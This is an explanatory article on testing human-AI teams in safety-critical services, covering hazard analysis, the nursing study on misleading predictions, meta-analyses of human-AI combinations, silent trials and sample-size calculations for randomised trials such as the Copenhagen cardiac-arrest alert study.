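A hazard analysis needs only a description of the planned system, so engineers can do one before anyone has written the software. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an example from air traffic control. The example uses an imaginary airport system but is based on a real incident from December 2023. In that incident, the crew of an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency lost a chance to land sooner because the controller "was faced with a complex and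 high workload scenario".

In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. An AI system and the controller each look at the traffic and work out where to fit it in. The system then displays its recommended landing order, and the controller either accepts it or uses her own plan. The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the controller's actions and the software's actions in separate columns, with arrows for what leads to what.
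2. Pick out the arrows that cross between the columns, such as the one from "recommend new landing sequence" to the controller's reading of it.
3. Check each of those arrows against a general list of failures, such as output that is unstable or that the operator can't understand in time.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the job. Here the recommended order might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to work out.
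5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues identify two possible causes of a recommendation that makes no sense to the controller. The traffic may be close to the limits of what the designers planned for, where the software performs worse, or small changes in the data may keep altering the recommended order. The immediate effect is that the controller gets no help with that aircraft. If it keeps happening, she may stop looking at the recommendations, including the good ones, or start accepting them without understanding them.

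A training course that urged controllers to trust the system would help those who ignore its recommendations but make the problem worse among those who accept them all. Dealing with the causes is probably better, for example by having the software keep its recommended order steady unless the traffic changes substantially. The paper also suggests monitoring for controllers who accept or reject recommendations unusually often, and warning controllers when the system nears its limits, though software may have trouble detecting this.

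The analysis can't show how likely these failures are, and it covers only the ones the analysts think of. Its results make a good list of scenes to test in a simulator. For example, testers could change the recommended order twice while a controller is reading it and see whether she notices.

### Operator, system and both together

Once the software exists, a service can score its messages against the records without involving an operator. Bishop and colleagues did this, valuing each report by how much searching it would save. Such scores let a developer compare two prompts in an afternoon. But an accurate message may be too long to read in time, and operators may do better with one that scores slightly worse if it prompts them to check.

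A test with operators should compare the operator alone, the system alone and both together, and measure each separately for cases where the system is right, is wrong or raises no alert. Suppose a service puts 100 real hazards through a simulator. The system describes 80 correctly, gets 10 wrong and raises no alert for the other 10. The invented figures below show how many hazards each arrangement handled correctly.

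| | System right (80) | System wrong (10) | System silent (10) | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator alone | 60 | 9 | 8 | 77 |
| System alone | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Both together | 78 | 3 | 5 | 86 |

Together, the operator and the system handle 86 hazards, more than either handles alone. But on the 20 hazards where the system fails, the operator handles 17 by herself and only 8 with the system's help. The total in the last column doesn't show this loss of nine because, with the system, she handles 18 more of the other 80. If the 20 hazards are on average more than twice as serious as the other 80, the service is worse off with the system than with the operator alone. They could easily be, since unusual emergencies are hard for software and may also be the most dangerous.

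The test needs two versions for cases where the system gives no warning. In one, the system has examined the case and missed the hazard. In the other, it is switched off or overloaded, as the Copenhagen software sometimes was. An operator who can see that the system is off may go back to checking everything, but one who can't will assume in both cases that there is no hazard.

The service should measure how well the operator works with her current tools before it introduces the AI, because after a year with it she may be out of practice. Once a system is in daily use, nobody sees what the person or the software would have done alone. For such systems, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes replaying some tasks with only a person and some with only the AI, with more replays for whichever comparison is less certain. In its clinical data, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without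 it, but no better than the model alone. A hospital that only compared clinicians with and without AI could draw the wrong conclusion about how to use the model.

### What misleading predictions did to nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, varied how good the AI was in a large experiment. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They always had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also had one of the following:

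- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- AI annotations that pointed out relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

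A loss can exceed 100% because the measure reflects how well participants told the two groups of patients apart. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% loss closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. At a 120% loss, the gap is −0.6, which means the nurses are more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

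An average over all the patients could hide this completely. Taking the middle of each range, and treating every prediction as either very good or very misleading,

average change = share very good × 60% − share misleading × 108%.

If one prediction in ten is misleading, the average gain is still about 43%, and it stays positive until about 36% of predictions are misleading. Real predictions mostly fall between the extremes, so a hospital can't use these figures as a forecast. But they show how a tool could get an excellent overall score while nurses miss the emergencies of one patient in ten.

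The nurses had also done well on some cases where the algorithm performed poorly, so in principle each could have compensated for the other's weaknesses. But misleading predictions led participants to misjudge patients whom nurses without AI had assessed easily. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, which makes laziness a less likely explanation.

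Annotations did little to help. On their own, their effects were similar to those of the predictions but weaker. Alongside a prediction, they barely changed the ratings, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". The annotations might have had more effect with a less dominant display, but the experiment didn't test one.

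Nearly all the participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how far experience helps. The small number of patients is a more serious limit, because one or two unusual cases among the ten could strongly affect the percentages, however many people reviewed them. Morey, Rayo and Woods also developed the testing method that the study demonstrates and are building software for it. Still, the result fits the mammogram and diagnosis experiments, in which wrong suggestions also made experts less likely to answer correctly.

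### What hundreds of experiments have found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly

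g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points lower.

The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that repeats the exercise for generative AI, such as language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from an almost entirely different set of studies.

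| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. A vendor can truthfully advertise the third row of the table without mentioning the fourth. Many experiments lack the data for the fourth row. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI alone.

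The 2024 averages combine cases with opposite results. The human and AI together did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
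| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for rejecting the software's answer. If this is right, a service should give the power to overrule a system to the operators who perform best without it, and it needs to test operators without the system to identify them.

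The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the kind of task. It was negative when people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed positive when they created something open-ended, such as a text (+0.19). The positive effect could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A hospital might therefore benefit from AI drafts of handoff notes but do worse with AI alerts, because writing a note is closer to open-ended creation, while responding to an alert means choosing between options.

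Dividing the work between the human and the AI looks promising. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better, but the experiments may have differed in other ways, so the idea needs testing before anyone relies on it. For the river warning, the software might calculate when the water will arrive while the officer finds out who is at the campsite and whether they can walk.

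Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The nursing experiment shows why a designer shouldn't rely on that gain.

The 2026 figures need some caution because AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the results it checked. Leaving out unusual experiments shrank the loss relative to the better of the human or the system alone from −0.35 to −0.20, so the direction of the finding seems more secure than its size.

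There is much less evidence on clinicians who use language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found just ten eligible studies. Only two could be used to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy, and the uncertainty range ran from a twelvefold fall to a thirty-threefold rise, so the estimate is compatible with almost any effect.

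People and AI make different mistakes, so combining their judgments could improve accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people working without AI were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items from tasks related to AI safety. Always picking the right answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, but no real method reliably came close. People who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors, and sending selected items to people didn't consistently improve accuracy across tasks.

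None of this justifies removing the operator whenever the AI scores higher. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, a person may be worth including because she prevents a few very serious errors, even if average accuracy drops. Which of the two is better also depends on how the service weighs different errors. The Copenhagen software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did but raised far more false alarms, so either could be judged better. Most counties wouldn't let software order an evacuation, so their practical choice is between the officer alone and the officer with the system. For them, a high score for the system alone is mainly a sign that the officer is not making full use of it.

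### Measuring more than accuracy

Operators' impressions are a poor guide to whether a system helps, so a test should time what they do. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

The test should measure the time from the first sign of the hazard to the correct action, which may come well after the operator opens the alert. It should also include hazards that the operator never acts on. Suppose operators alone recognise 8 of 10 hazards, in 60 seconds each. With the system, they recognise the same eight in 55 seconds each and the two hard ones in 180 seconds each. The average time to recognition rises from 60 to 80 seconds, although the operators did better on every hazard. A curve showing the share of hazards recognised by each second avoids this problem because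 it counts missed hazards as not yet recognised. Blomberg and colleagues used such curves in Copenhagen.

An operator can also take the right action without understanding the situation, simply by following a recommendation. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, can detect this in a simulator. The tester freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions that cover her three levels of situation awareness. The tester then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. For the river warning, the questions might be these:

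| Level | Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Which gauge has stopped sending new readings? | The town gauge |
| Comprehension | Does the town reading show that the river is steady? | No, it is an old number |
| Projection | When could water first reach the campsite? | 04:30 |

An officer who orders the evacuation but gets these wrong has followed the software's suggestion, and would probably have followed a bad one too. The method has drawbacks. Freezing the simulation interrupts the work, and the questions tell operators what to watch for next time, so testers have to vary both the questions and the timing. The method also relies on memory, and a good operator may not remember a number that she knows she can look up. It works only in simulation, because nobody can freeze a live emergency call.

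Workload is harder to measure well. Testers often use the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. A low score may mean that the system has taken over tedious work, or that the operator has stopped checking it. The SAGAT answers help distinguish the two. If workload falls and the answers stay good, the system is helping, but if the answers get worse too, the operator is probably paying less attention to the task. Testers can also give the operator a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If she gets slower at it, the main task is taking more of her attention.

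The last measure is the number of unneeded responses. A system that sent an ambulance to every caller would have perfect sensitivity, so a test that counts only recognised hazards will favour systems that alert too often. Testers need harmless cases in the simulator as well as real hazards, preferably in roughly their natural proportions. This is hard when the hazard is rare. At a rate of one cardiac arrest in 152 calls, a dispatcher could spend a whole day in the simulator without meeting one. Most simulations therefore contain a much higher proportion of hazards than real work does, which keeps operators alert and makes the system's warnings seem more believable than they would at work.

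### Running the system silently

Silent running removes that distortion. The system processes live cases, but operators don't see its output, so it can't influence them. Researchers then compare the output with what happened. Because the operators are working normally, the service learns how well the operator and the system each do alone on the same cases.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. In development, the model had an AUC of 0.90, where AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. In a silent trial, which tested the model on live patients without showing doctors its predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Had the hospital shown doctors this version, they would have received random advice from a model with an excellent published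 score. The researchers found that the children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

A good silent run doesn't guarantee that the system will help. In Copenhagen, the software's sensitivity was 84.1% on past calls and 85.0% on live ones, so the researchers had predicted it closely, but they couldn't learn from this whether dispatchers would act on the alerts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital evaluation that hid AI results from radiologists, partly to avoid automation bias. Hiding the results protects patients during the test, but it also prevents the test from measuring that bias.

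Hiding the output creates a problem when the system detects something the staff have missed. For a slow hazard, such as a possible tumour, a separate reviewer could look at the hidden results within a day or two and tell the doctor about anything serious. For a cardiac arrest there is no time for that, so the service has to accept that some correct alerts will go unseen until it knows whether the alerts are worth showing.

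Hospitals have no agreed way to run these tests. Researchers at Adelaide University reviewed silent trials worldwide and found huge variation in methods and measures (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). At a minimum, a service should decide in advance how accurate the system must be before operators see its output, and repeat the silent trial whenever the supplier changes the model.

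### How many real hazards a trial needs

Only a randomised trial can reliably show that displaying the output changes what happens to people, and few AI products undergo one. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials and found that just three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

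A trial has to include enough real hazards to distinguish an improvement from luck. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the share of hazards that operators recognise without the system, and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of finding a difference when the system makes none, and an 80% chance, called the trial's power, of detecting a real improvement.

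| Recognised without the system | Recognised with it | Real hazards needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| 90% | 95% | about 430 |
| 90.5% | 93.1% | about 1,740 |

For the second row, the bracketed sum is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430. The required number grows quickly as the expected gain shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the gain.

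The figures in the table are numbers of hazards, not calls. At the Copenhagen rate of one arrest in 152 calls, a trial would need about 131,000 calls to find 860 arrests, before any exclusions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting only a 0.5% chance of a false finding for new claims, which would raise the number further, from 430 to about 730. It also warns that people in the control group may use AI tools on their own or pick up habits from colleagues who have the system. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Each dispatcher saw alerts on only some calls, and may have learned from those alerts and then done better on the calls without them.

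Assigning whole dispatchers to one group or the other would reduce that problem, but one dispatcher's results tend to resemble each other, so each extra call adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of hazards per dispatcher and ρ is how similar her results are, from 0 to 1. With 20 hazards each and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.38, and the 430 becomes nearly 600.

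### What the Copenhagen result rules out

The Copenhagen researchers designed their trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, with 356 calls in each group and 95% power. They analysed 318 calls with a visible alert and 336 without. Dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition with the alert would have been a gain of only 9.5 points, less than the trial was designed to detect.

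The plan probably assumed a much lower starting point. For 95% power, the 7.85 in the formula becomes about 13, and a figure of 356 then corresponds to a rise from roughly 78% to 88%. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests during the trial, which is close to that 78%. But only calls that the software had flagged could enter the trial, and those arrests were evidently easier for people to recognise too. A few months of silent running would have shown how often dispatchers already recognised the arrests that the software flagged.

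The observed gain was 2.6 points, and a standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range of about −1.6 to +6.8 points. The same counts give a P value of about .23, while the paper reports .15, but neither is near the usual threshold of .05. The range is wide relative to the share of arrests that dispatchers missed. At the top of the range, the alert would have prevented about 70% of those misses, and at the bottom it would have increased them by about 17%. If the true gain was 2.6 points, a trial of this size had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

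The trial therefore makes a gain in recognition of more than about 7 points unlikely, but a smaller, worthwhile gain is still possible, so it doesn't show that the alert had no effect on recognition. The trial is more informative about speed, because the published average times and their spread make an improvement of more than about 15 seconds unlikely.

Detecting a 2.6-point gain with 80% power would take about 3,480 arrests in total. Copenhagen needed 16 months to collect 654, so a trial of that size there would take about seven years. The supplier would surely have replaced the software long before it ended. Ten centres of the same size could finish in about nine months, if they all used the same software version throughout.
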